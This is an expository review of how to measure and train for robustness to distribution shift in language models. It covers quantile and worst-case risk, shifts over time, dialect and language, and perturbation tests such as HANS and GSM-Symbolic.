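None of this shows that a low average risk goes with poor robustness. A classifier that used only the animal's shape would have zero risk in every domain, so it would minimise both the worst-case risk and the average risk for any Q. The classifiers in the theorems fail because their training data contain too few exceptions and because of how gradient descent handles such data. A developer whose Q gave substantial weight to cows on sand would see the failure as a higher average risk. Markov's inequality still applies to "large subsets", so a model with a low average risk can do badly in many domains only if those domains have a low total probability under Q.

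The theorems do support a warning about pooling, which is relevant to text because misleading correlations are common there. But the theorems are about linear models, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other kinds of failure in deep networks.

### Quantile risk

Eastwood and colleagues also think the worst case is too conservative, since the worst outcomes are unlikely in practice. They instead ask for good performance with high probability, keeping Q but replacing the average with a quantile.

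If one draws a domain at random from Q and records the model's risk there, the result is a random number. Each model thus has its own distribution of risks, and this distribution is much easier to handle than Q, since it is a distribution over single numbers and not over whole domains. The quantile risk at level α is the smallest level that the risk stays at or below with probability at least α:

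q_f(α) = min { t : P(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α }, for e drawn from Q.

Quantile risk minimization chooses the model with the lowest q_f(α). For A and B, the winner depends on α.

| α | Quantile risk of A (%) | Quantile risk of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 45 | 25 |

At α = 1 the quantile is the worst case, except that it ignores domains with zero probability. At α = 0.5 it is the median, which Eastwood and colleagues equate with the average only if the mean and median of the risks are equal for every model under consideration. They differ for A, whose median risk is 10% and average risk is 13.5%, because one bad domain raises the average but not the median. Such lopsided distributions are probably common, since risks can't fall below zero but can be very high in a few domains.

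A developer can estimate risks only for a limited number of training domains, and the highest of these may be well below the highest risk in future domains. Empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), the practical version of the method, therefore smooths the estimates. It places a small bell curve over each measured risk, adds the curves together and takes the α-quantile of the result. The right-hand tail of the smoothed curve extends beyond the highest measured risk, so the method makes some allowance for domains worse than any in training. The size of that allowance depends on the width of the bell curves, so choosing a width amounts to making an assumption about the tail. As α approaches 1, EQRM increasingly penalises differences between the training risks, as risk extrapolation does. On the coloured digits it did about as well as risk extrapolation, scoring 71.4%.

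Eastwood and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimate. In simplified form it says that, with high probability, for all models in the class at once,

|q_f(α − ε₂) − q̂_f(α)| ≤ ε₁,

where q̂_f is the estimated quantile. The error ε₁ in the level of risk goes to zero as the number of examples per domain grows. The error ε₂ is in the probability, and only more domains reduce it. If ε₂ were 0.2, a developer who aimed for a probability of 0.9 would have a guarantee only for 0.7, and for classifier A that is the difference between a risk of 20% and one of 10%.

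A tester may need many domains to see the tail at all. For one fixed model, the probability that all N measured risks fall below the α-quantile is at most α^N when the domains are drawn randomly. To be 95% sure of including at least one domain as bad as the 0.9-quantile, a tester needs 29 randomly drawn domains, and for the 0.99-quantile, 299.

The quantile depends as much as the average does on domains being randomly drawn. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that training and test domains are rarely independent draws from one distribution. They suggest collecting data with this in mind, for example by labelling data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before using a system in all of them. Given random draws, their bound makes no assumption about the type of shift.

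They tested the method on two data sets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. In one, the task is to name the animal species in photographs from automatic cameras. Each camera is a domain, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. The loss here isn't the 0-or-1 loss, so risks can exceed 1.

| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Worst camera |
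|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for the 0.9-quantile or the 0.99-quantile gave the best result at that quantile. Group DRO did worse than pooling even on the worst camera, so minimising the worst training risk did not carry over to new cameras. Oddly, EQRM also beat pooling on the mean, which pooling is designed to optimise. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones. Either would violate the assumption behind the method.

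The second data set, on properties of molecules, has over 40,000 test domains. As expected, pooling had the lowest mean risk (0.051, against 0.053 for EQRM with α = 0.99), while EQRM reduced the 0.9-quantile from 0.13 to 0.11 and the highest risk from 16.04 to 7.16. But the domains contain only 3.6 examples on average, so the extremes partly reflect chance. The published figures for group DRO on this data set seem to include a copying error, since all the quantiles are identical to those for the cameras.

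On DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks, EQRM had an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for pooling, 60.9% for group DRO and 64.6% for CORAL, the best method in the comparison. These benchmarks have only four or six domains each, too few to compare tails. None of the experiments used text, so the case for quantile risk in language models depends more on the argument than on these results.

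### The mean over the worst domains

A quantile doesn't measure how high the risk is beyond it. If A's error on dialect posts rose from 45% to 100%, its 0.9-quantile would still be 20%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does reflect such a change, because it is the mean risk over the worst domains that together make up a share s of Q's weight. For the worst 10%, CVaR is 45% for A and 25% for B. For the worst 30%, which also includes the tweets, it is 28.3% for A and 20.3% for B. At s = 1, it equals the ordinary average.

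CVaR also partly addresses the problem of unknown frequencies. It equals the highest average risk under any domain distribution that gives each domain at most 1/s times its weight in Q. A developer who thinks the true frequencies could be up to twice the estimates can therefore set s to 0.5, which gives a CVaR of 21% for A and 18.2% for B. Both classifiers have a CVaR of about 17.1% at s = 0.7, so A's advantage disappears once the true frequencies could be more than 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times the estimates.

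Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied this to models that predict text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on restaurant and other reviews from Yelp had a perplexity of 32 on new ones. Adding nine news sentences to the training data for every Yelp sentence raised this to 43, even though all the same reviews were still included, because standard training favours common kinds of text and reviews were now rare.

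Taking CVaR over individual sentences gave much worse results, with a perplexity above 80. The worst sentences in a large corpus are mostly garbled, and training concentrated on them. Oren and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to sort the sentences into ten topics and considered only the worst mixtures of topics. With s = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the data can receive a weight of up to 50%.

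Oren and colleagues also changed the loss. News is inherently harder to predict than reviews, so a model trained to equalise the raw losses concentrates almost entirely on news. They therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, taken from a very simple language model, so that a topic counted as bad only if the model could improve on it.

With both changes, perplexity on Yelp was 5.5 points lower than with standard training, which recovers about half of the lost performance. It was also about 4 points lower on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When the training data were all Yelp reviews, and no protection was necessary, setting s to 0.2 raised perplexity by about 2 points. The models were tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows that the choice of domains and loss can matter more than the choice between an average and a worst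 case.

Much of the later work uses the worst-case idea to train language models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several examples, including DoReMi, a 2023 method that runs group DRO on a small model to decide how much of each domain to include when pretraining a large one. Others have applied group DRO to training on human preferences, so that a model serves several groups of people, and to distillation, in which one model learns from another. According to the paper, outliers tend to dominate the worst case, as the garbled sentences did for Oren and colleagues. One remedy is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest loss, though this may also remove rare but valid text.

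Researchers have also used groups that are not domains in the usual sense. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, because frequent or easy prompts can otherwise dominate the average. To reduce bias, *RobustDebias* (2026) uses groups such as sentences with gendered language and sentences with religious terms.

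According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, as well as strong regularization, meaning constraints that stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. Without these constraints, a large network can reach almost zero training loss in every group, and reweighting the groups then has no effect. The group labels may also not match the correlation that misleads the model. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes average-case training, group DRO and quantile risk minimization, as well as a variant of group DRO for such mismatches, which also reweights the examples within each group.

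## Shifts that occur naturally: source, time, dialect and language

Average, worst-case and quantile risk all require a collection of domains. Testers can build one from existing texts, which already differ in where they appeared, when they were written, who wrote them and in which language. Each of these differences allows a different kind of test, and some tests isolate the intended difference much better than others.

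### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers and sorted their 619 experiments using the GenBench taxonomy. The published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. The taxonomy classifies each experiment by why researchers ran it and which ability interested them, such as generalizing to new domains, languages or tasks. It also classifies the shift by what changes, where the change comes from, and at which stage of training or testing it arises.

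Hupkes and colleagues use "covariate shift" in the usual sense but call concept shift "label shift". They call it a full shift when both the inputs and the correct answers to given inputs change. The vast majority of the experiments concern covariate shift. Concept shift is an awkward test because, when the same sentence has one correct label in training and another in testing, it is unclear what a good model should do.

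A shift can come from differences between two natural data sets, such as Amazon reviews and tweets. A researcher can also create one by splitting a natural corpus by a chosen property, for instance by putting all the long sentences in the test set, or by generating some or all of the data. Almost half of the experiments use differences between natural corpora, and only 11% use wholly generated data.

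A modern language model has pretraining data, test data and often fine-tuning data, and a shift can occur between any two of them. The tweets in the T5 experiment differed from the reviews used for fine-tuning, but T5's pretraining data may have included similar posts. When researchers prompt a pretrained model without fine-tuning it, the only possible shift is between the test data and the pretraining data, which they often can't inspect. Hupkes and colleagues found that researchers often simply assume a shift in such experiments, and that the share of assumed shifts had grown.

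One formula covers most of these cases. Imagine a base distribution over all the texts in question, where each text has a label y and some property τ, such as its date. Selecting on τ gives the training and test distributions:

P_train(x, y) = P_base(x, y | τ satisfies the training rule)

P_test(x, y) = P_base(x, y | τ satisfies the test rule)

The formula also shows why natural shifts are hard to interpret. Selecting texts from 2019 also selects that year's topics, slang and authors. This is fine for estimating average risk, since users' texts will differ in all these ways at once. But to learn why a model fails, a tester has to vary τ and hold as much else fixed as possible.

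### Source and topic

More than 30% of the studies in the review test generalization across domains, which are collections of texts that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, letters, government documents, phone calls and biomedical papers. In these tests, the source of the text varies but the task stays the same.

The easiest way to build a test of a shift in source is to take two existing data sets for the same task, but these usually differ in more than their source. Different people wrote the questions, followed different instructions and had different ideas of what counts as a good answer. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, note that even human scores differ by 10 points between two well-known question-answering data sets. They therefore made new test sets that differed only in the source of the text.

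They started with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each example has a paragraph from Wikipedia, a question about it and an answer that is a stretch of text in the paragraph. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answers. Miller and colleagues ran the original code on four sources: other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the original interface and instructions. They then tested over 100 models that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

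The new Wikipedia set serves as a control. If S is the old test set, drawn from distribution D, and S′ is a new one, drawn from D′, the difference in a model's average loss L is

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracketed term is the effect of years of tuning models to the same test set, the second is the effect of the shift, and the third is sampling error in the new set. Scores on the new Wikipedia set differed from the old ones by only 1.5 points on average, so overfitting to the old test set and small differences in data collection can explain very little of a larger drop.

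The average drop was 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Some individual scores follow, along with those of the researchers, who practised on 500 examples and then answered about 1,000 questions per test set.

| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
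| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The human scores are important because one domain may be harder than another. Humans scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia set than on the original test set, and 3.0 points lower on Amazon. The change of source therefore lowered human scores by about 0.3 points, compared with 10 for BERT-Large. Since humans could still answer the Amazon questions, most of the models' loss was avoidable.

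The cause of the drop is less clear. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had more answers of a difficult type, more questions phrased unlike the passage, or more questions that required reasoning across sentences. Such differences existed but explained little or none of the drop. The size of the drop also depended on the model as well as the source. XLNet had the highest score on SQuAD but lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, where BERT lost about 2. Training on more varied data helped some models. The best of a group trained on six question-answering data sets beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others in the group gained little or nothing.

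These models date from 2020 or earlier, and their scores are a poor guide to current systems, which were probably pretrained on many product reviews. The design is still instructive because it is close to pure covariate shift. The answer has to be in the passage, so the correct answer to a question can hardly depend on which website the passage came from. The correct sentiment label for a text can depend on its source, as the review "Completely unpredictable" showed.

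### Time

A test of shift over time keeps the source fixed and varies the date of writing. Almost every deployed model faces this shift, since people keep writing after its training data ends. The theorems on average risk assume that training and future domains are independent draws from the same Q. Shift over time violates this assumption because a developer can't sample text that hasn't been written yet.

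Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how a shift in time affects text prediction. They trained one model on documents up to September 2017 and a second model of the same design on equally many documents, some of them from 2018 and 2019. They then compared the two on the same test documents from 2018 and 2019. They used this comparison because the monthly rise in the first model's perplexity is an unreliable measure, since some months have longer documents, which are harder to predict.

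| Test documents | Perplexity, training data up to date | Perplexity, training data end in 2017 | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3 |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9 |

The increases are not directly comparable, because the up-to-date model had a bigger advantage in the larger news collection. About 35% of its training documents there came from the test period, compared with 6% in the WMT collection. In all three collections, however, the older model fell further behind as the test documents became more recent.

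The losses were greatest on names and numbers, and greater for politics and sport than for lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that were frequent in the WMT test documents but rare or absent in training, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a poisoning in 2018. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, five times its overall perplexity. It was 695 on a word's first occurrence in a document. On the second occurrence, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's context and 2,719 if not. The model could handle an unfamiliar word by copying it from earlier in the document, which suggests that including the relevant new terms in the prompt would reverse part of the drop in performance.

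A model with 60% more parameters made better predictions overall but went out of date just as fast. Both models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger ones. Still, increasing a model's size alone doesn't give it information about events that happened after its training data ended.

Perplexity gives little idea of how much worse a practical application would perform. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied eight tasks on tweets, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled data from one period at a time. They held the test set fixed and varied the training period, since test sets from different years might not be equally hard.

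Let S(t′ → t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. Luu and colleagues define

D(t′ → t) = −[S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)] × sign(t′ − t).

If a model does worse the further its training data are from the test period, in either direction, D is negative for older training data and positive for newer, and its values lie roughly on a rising line. The slope of the best-fitting line, averaged over test periods, is the number of points lost per year.

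The yearly loss was 7.72 points for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet and 5.46 for identifying which of three news outlets published an article. It was 0.96 for deciding whether a name in a tweet belongs to a person, an organization or a place, and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The party and name tasks both use tweets, but performance falls eight times as fast on the party task. The effect of a shift therefore depends on the task as well as the text, and no single distance between the tweets of two years can predict it.

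The party task shows how several types of shift can combine. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from 2015 but only 48.4 on tweets from 2020, which is about what guessing would give. Part of the drop came from a change in label frequencies. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by over two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. This roughly doubled one party's share of the tweets and halved the other's. If the error rate for each party had stayed the same, the overall error rate could have little more than doubled, from perhaps 8% to 16%, so the rest of the drop must have come from other shifts.

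Most of the drop must therefore have another cause, and concept shift is a likely one. An attack on "the president" probably came from a Republican in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump. A model can't learn this reversal from unlabelled text. Further pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score only from 48.4 to 50.8, whereas fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 gave a score of 78.0.

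Further pretraining did help in one of the scientific tasks, classifying the technical terms in computer science abstracts. A model fine-tuned on abstracts from before 2000 scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016. Extra pretraining raised this to 66.8 with scientific text from 2010 to 2016 and to 66.4 with scientific text from before 2000, so nearly all the benefit came from training on more scientific text, whatever its date.

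### When a fact changes

Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017. A model trained on earlier text will name her predecessor as prime minister. Whether this error counts as concept shift or missing knowledge depends on what the input contains.

When New Zealand gets a new prime minister, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" changes, although the input stays the same. This is concept shift, and no model that sees only the question can be right both before and after the change.

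If the question also specifies December 2017, its correct answer never changes. Questions about recent dates become more common, which is formally covariate shift, and one model could answer the questions for every date correctly. An older model fails because its training data doesn't contain the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with 438 dated questions about government officials, using models whose pretraining data ended in different years from 2012 to 2019. Models whose data ended earlier were substantially less accurate on questions about 2019. This failure is better described as missing knowledge, since adding the date to the question removes the ambiguity but doesn't supply the name.

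The input may also contain the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, together with the articles. One model was pretrained on text through 2008 and the other on text through 2009, and both scored an F1 of 47. A search tool that puts a current news article into the prompt relies on the same effect, because the model can read the answer instead of recalling it.

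Newer results suggest that supplying the text is not always enough. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% when passages had changed since pretraining. One possible explanation is that models rely on the old version of a passage, which they have memorized, instead of using the new one. The small models of 2021 would have memorized less, so this would have affected them less.

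Average risk treats all these errors alike, whatever their cause, but it depends on what the loss counts as an error. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes cases in which language models give the right answer with a wrong date, such as correctly stating that a tradition is on UNESCO's heritage list but getting the date wrong. A loss based only on the answer would be 0 in these cases, although the wrong date would mislead someone relying on it.

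### Dialect and writer group

Another kind of test varies the writer but keeps the task and, ideally, the subject matter the same. Grammar, spelling and vocabulary change, while the opinion or request the model has to recognise may stay the same. Wang and colleagues list dialects, speakers and grammatical errors among the natural differences that should not make a robust model worse. Hupkes and colleagues treat dialects as domains, citing a 2016 study of Standard American English and African-American English by Blodgett and colleagues.

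One way to test robustness across dialects is to collect texts from each group of speakers and have people label them. But groups tend to write about different things, so a difference in scores may reflect topic as well as dialect. The tester also rarely knows who wrote a text and has to infer the writer's group from something like location. Another way is to express the same content in two varieties of a language. This holds the topic fixed, but the texts are no longer spontaneous writing, and if software does the rewriting, the test belongs with those that use generated data.

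A tester also has to decide whether the domains are varieties of language or groups of people. The two differ because someone who writes in dialect to friends may use standard English in a product review. Suppose a classifier mislabels 45% of dialect posts and 10% of posts in standard English, and members of some group write 60% of their posts in dialect. The risk is 45% for the dialect, which shows where the classifier fails, but 31% for the group, which is how often its members get a wrong result. With consistent weights, both ways of dividing the same posts give the same average risk, but the worst case and the quantiles can differ.

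The same words can mean different things to speakers of different dialects, so a change of dialect may not be pure covariate shift. "Quite good" is often faint praise in Britain and more sincere praise in the United States. If a developer's labels came from American annotators, a test on British reviews would involve both unfamiliar wording and changed meanings.

A model can also serve a group of people badly even if they write like everyone else. Hupkes and colleagues describe a 2018 finding by Dixon and colleagues that classifiers for toxic comments gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" was common in the toxic comments of the training data, so the classifiers learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. That rule fails on a forum where gay people talk about their lives, because the word appears there mostly in harmless comments.

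An average can hide such failures if the group is small, so Hupkes and colleagues point to accuracy on the worst-served group as a way to detect them. They also found that fairness motivated only 3% of the experiments they reviewed, although their search terms may have missed some.

Evidence on dialect from recent models is indirect. Seegmiller and Preum tested models on one user group's chatbot prompts, comparing models fine-tuned on that group's prompts with models fine-tuned on another group's. The models fine-tuned on another group's prompts lost 88% of the comparisons on average. But the study grouped people by when they started using the chatbot and how often they used it, so the result shows that user groups differ without isolating the effect of dialect.

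### Language

A cross-language test changes the language but keeps the task the same, such as judging whether a review is positive. Researchers usually take a model pretrained on many languages, fine-tune it on labelled examples in one, typically English, and test it in the others without further training. Hupkes and colleagues report a 2019 study by Pires and colleagues that did this with multilingual BERT, a Google model pretrained on about a hundred languages. After fine-tuning on English, the model did well even in languages with other scripts, but it had systematic problems with languages whose word order is very different from English, such as Japanese.

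The shift in such a test is between the fine-tuning data and the test data. Multilingual BERT had already been pretrained on a great deal of Japanese text, so the experiment measures how well a skill learned from English labels transfers to another language in the pretraining data, not to a language absent from it.

As with dialects, the test texts can be translations or originals. Translating an English test set keeps the content the same in every language, but translated Japanese differs from what Japanese people write, and the topics remain those of English speakers. Original texts change the topic along with the language, but they are closer to what users will type, which makes them the better choice for measuring average risk.

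Researchers disagree on whether a new language is a new domain or a new task. Hupkes and colleagues treat language as a separate category from domain and task. Yang and colleagues list a text in an unseen language as an example of an out-of-distribution input, which suggests a domain. Tamang and colleagues offer a more precise criterion from research on transfer learning, where a domain consists of the possible inputs and their distribution, and a task consists of the possible outputs and the rule that maps inputs to outputs. By this criterion, classifying the sentiment of reviews in a new language, such as Japanese, is the same task in a new domain, because "positive" and "negative" keep their meaning. Predicting the next word of a Japanese text changes both the domain and the task, because the outputs are now Japanese words.

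A language can be a domain in the formula for average risk, provided that inputs and outputs are simply strings of characters. English and Japanese have almost no texts in common, and the same is true of reviews and tweets. But reviews and tweets share most of their words, so a classifier that has learned from reviews that "love" is a positive sign can use this on Twitter. Wang and colleagues point out that the vocabularies in cross-language studies can be very different, whereas photographs and sketches use the same range of pixel values. When the vocabularies differ this much, a model can transfer what it has learned only if pretraining has connected the two languages. For a model trained only on English, classifying sentiment in Japanese is effectively a new task, although the formula treats it as a new domain.

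Whether a language counts as a domain or a separate task affects the average risk, because separate tasks are left out of the average. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% in English and 40% in other languages, which make up a quarter of all requests. Its average risk is 17.5% if languages are domains and 10% if only English belongs to the task.

Including the other languages requires choosing how to weight them. Weighting by number of speakers would give Swahili or Bengali far more weight than weighting by the requests a system currently receives. Request counts also depend on how good the system already is. If people who get poor answers in Swahili switch to English or stop asking, Swahili's share of the requests falls, and so does the measured average risk, although the model is no better.

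## Shifts made by the tester: noise, rewording and challenge sets

Texts from two sources differ in many ways, so a natural shift seldom shows which difference caused the errors. A tester who wants to know how much misspelling alone harms a sentiment classifier can take its test reviews, misspell some words and run the classifier again. The topic, the writer and the opinion stay the same. The tester also doesn't need to relabel the texts, because the correct answer either stays the same or follows from the old one by a known rule.

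Such a test creates a new domain. The tester draws a text x with correct answer y from an ordinary domain e, and then an edited text x′ from a distribution K(x′ | x), which says how likely each edit is. If y′ is the correct answer to x′, the risk in the new domain is

R_K(f) = E_{(x, y) ~ P_e} E_{x′ ~ K(x′ | x)} [ℓ(f(x′), y′)].

The tester knows K exactly, unlike Q, because they wrote it. But R_K(f) helps to estimate the average risk only if K resembles the variation in users' texts and the tester knows how much weight Q gives to texts of that kind.

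### Typing noise

The simplest edits change single characters. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. A swap might turn "The food was wonderful" into "The food was wodnerful". People read both versions the same way, but a model that has never seen "wodnerful" may not recognize the only word that marks the review as positive.

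K usually picks the positions at random. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a finger that misses a key tends to land on a neighboring one. Kumar and Mishra also include errors made by speech recognition and by software that reads scanned pages. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words that are spelled correctly, which random character swaps rarely produce.

The error rate also depends on who chooses the typo. Suppose a short review has 50 possible swaps of neighboring letters, and the classifier misclassifies it after two of them, both in "wonderful". A random swap then causes an error 4% of the time, whereas an attacker who can try all 50 always succeeds. This is the difference between average and adversarial risk. If only one such review in ten contains a swap, typos add 0.4 percentage points to the error rate on these reviews.

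K also includes the strength of the noise. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticizes earlier arithmetic tests for applying one type of edit at one strength. It applies seven families of edits at increasing strengths to the same 100 problems, which gives a curve for each model. A tester would still need to know how often each strength occurs to turn the curve into an average.

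### Rewording and prompt format

A paraphrase rewords a text without changing its meaning. For example, "I couldn't put this book down" might become "This book kept me reading to the end". Here K is whatever a human or a program writes. Li and colleagues note that attacks seldom use paraphrases because accurate ones are hard to generate. If a program wrote "I was unable to set this book on the table", it would change the meaning, and the tester would blame the model for the resulting error.

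Rewording a problem or reordering its statements can change accuracy substantially. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which reordering the statements in arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by over 30%. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which small changes of phrasing lowered accuracy by up to 42.1% in one case and raised it by up to 35.3% in another. These are the extremes of many comparisons, so they are closer to a worst case over wordings than to an average. If some rewordings help and others hurt, the average change may be small.

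Prompt format is everything around the question, such as capital letters, separators and worked examples. A tester might replace "Q:" with "QUESTION –" without changing the question. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options is also part of the format. Barker and colleagues cite a finding that reordering the options in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, can change a model's rank by up to eight places.

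Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, rewrote the worked examples that come before the question in a common arithmetic test. When the solutions were reworded in plain English, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B fell sharply, and many of its answers were empty. They suggest that the model could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. A score on such a test depends on both arithmetic and the ability to copy a layout.

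The right average over formats depends on who writes the prompt. A company whose product always uses the same template can choose the format that works best, and its K gives that format probability 1. Chatbot users phrase and lay out their own requests, so the variation is part of Q. Testers often give every format on a list the same weight, which fits neither case.

### Edits that change the correct answer

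A model could pass many noise and paraphrase tests by never changing its output. Such a model would fail on contrast sets, where a small edit changes the correct answer. For example, the negative film review "The plot was predictable and I was bored throughout" might become the positive review "The plot was unpredictable and I was gripped throughout".

Li and colleagues describe two ways of producing such pairs. Gardner and colleagues (2020) relied on experts who knew the data set's weaknesses. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had annotators rewrite film reviews and other texts to fit a different label while keeping most of the original. They called the rewritten texts counterfactual examples. Words that only tended to accompany the old label therefore remain, and a classifier that depends on them gets the new version wrong.

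These sets are more informative when the tester scores pairs, counting a pair as correct only if both labels are right. A classifier that ignores the edited words gives both versions the same label, so it gets half of the texts right but none of the pairs. Random guessing between two labels would also get half of the texts right, but a quarter of the pairs.

Editors choose the changes rather than sampling them at random, and they write one or a few new versions of each text, so the average covers only the changes they thought of. A low score is good evidence that the model relies on the wrong words, but it doesn't estimate how often this will cause errors on users' texts.

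### Challenge sets against shortcuts

A challenge set targets one suspected shortcut. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The lawyer smiled" follows from "The lawyer smiled and the judge left" but not from "The judge beside the lawyer smiled", although both contain all of its words. In ordinary training data, when two sentences share many words, the second usually follows from the first, so a model can do well by counting shared words.

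HANS, a challenge set by McCoy and colleagues (2019), consists of sentence pairs that overlap heavily, including many in which the first sentence does not imply the second. A program generates the pairs from grammatical templates, so K is a choice of template followed by a choice of words to fill it. A model that relied entirely on overlap would get every invalid pair wrong, even if it scored 90% on ordinary test items.

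Such a failure may make little difference to the average risk. If misleading pairs of this kind made up 1% of all inputs, getting every one wrong would add at most one percentage point. HANS can show that a model uses the shortcut, but its templates don't measure how common such pairs are among all inputs.

Li and colleagues list shortcuts in many other tasks. Annotators often wrote contradictions by adding a "no" or "never", so models learned to associate these words with contradiction. In a set of *New York Times* articles, 88.6% of the reference summaries came from the first half of the article. A summarizer that ignored the second half would do well on these articles but badly on reports that put their findings last. For question answering, Jia and Liang (2017) inserted a sentence that shared words with the question but didn't answer it, and models tended to answer from that sentence.

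### Redrawing the numbers in a problem

Arithmetic problems allow many more edits, because a program can compute the new answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one original question, there are 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the remaining 14 are bouncy balls. A new version might have 185 toys, with 40 blocks, 25 animals and 20 rings, which leaves 100 balls.

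K draws the values at random from ranges that the researchers set, subject to conditions such as a whole-number answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 versions of each question to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each. Every template has the same weight. A tester can also draw new questions after a model has been trained. This isn't possible with a translation of a fixed set of redrawn questions, which is why *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) calls an earlier translation a static benchmark.

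The table gives the accuracy of eight of the 25 models, in percent. The last column is for problems with an added irrelevant remark.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Redrawn questions (mean of 50 sets) | Standard deviation between sets | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 |
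| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 77.4 |

Most models did worse on the redrawn questions, with drops ranging from a fraction of a point to almost 12 points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also drew the much broader conclusion that current language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

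### The dispute over the statistics

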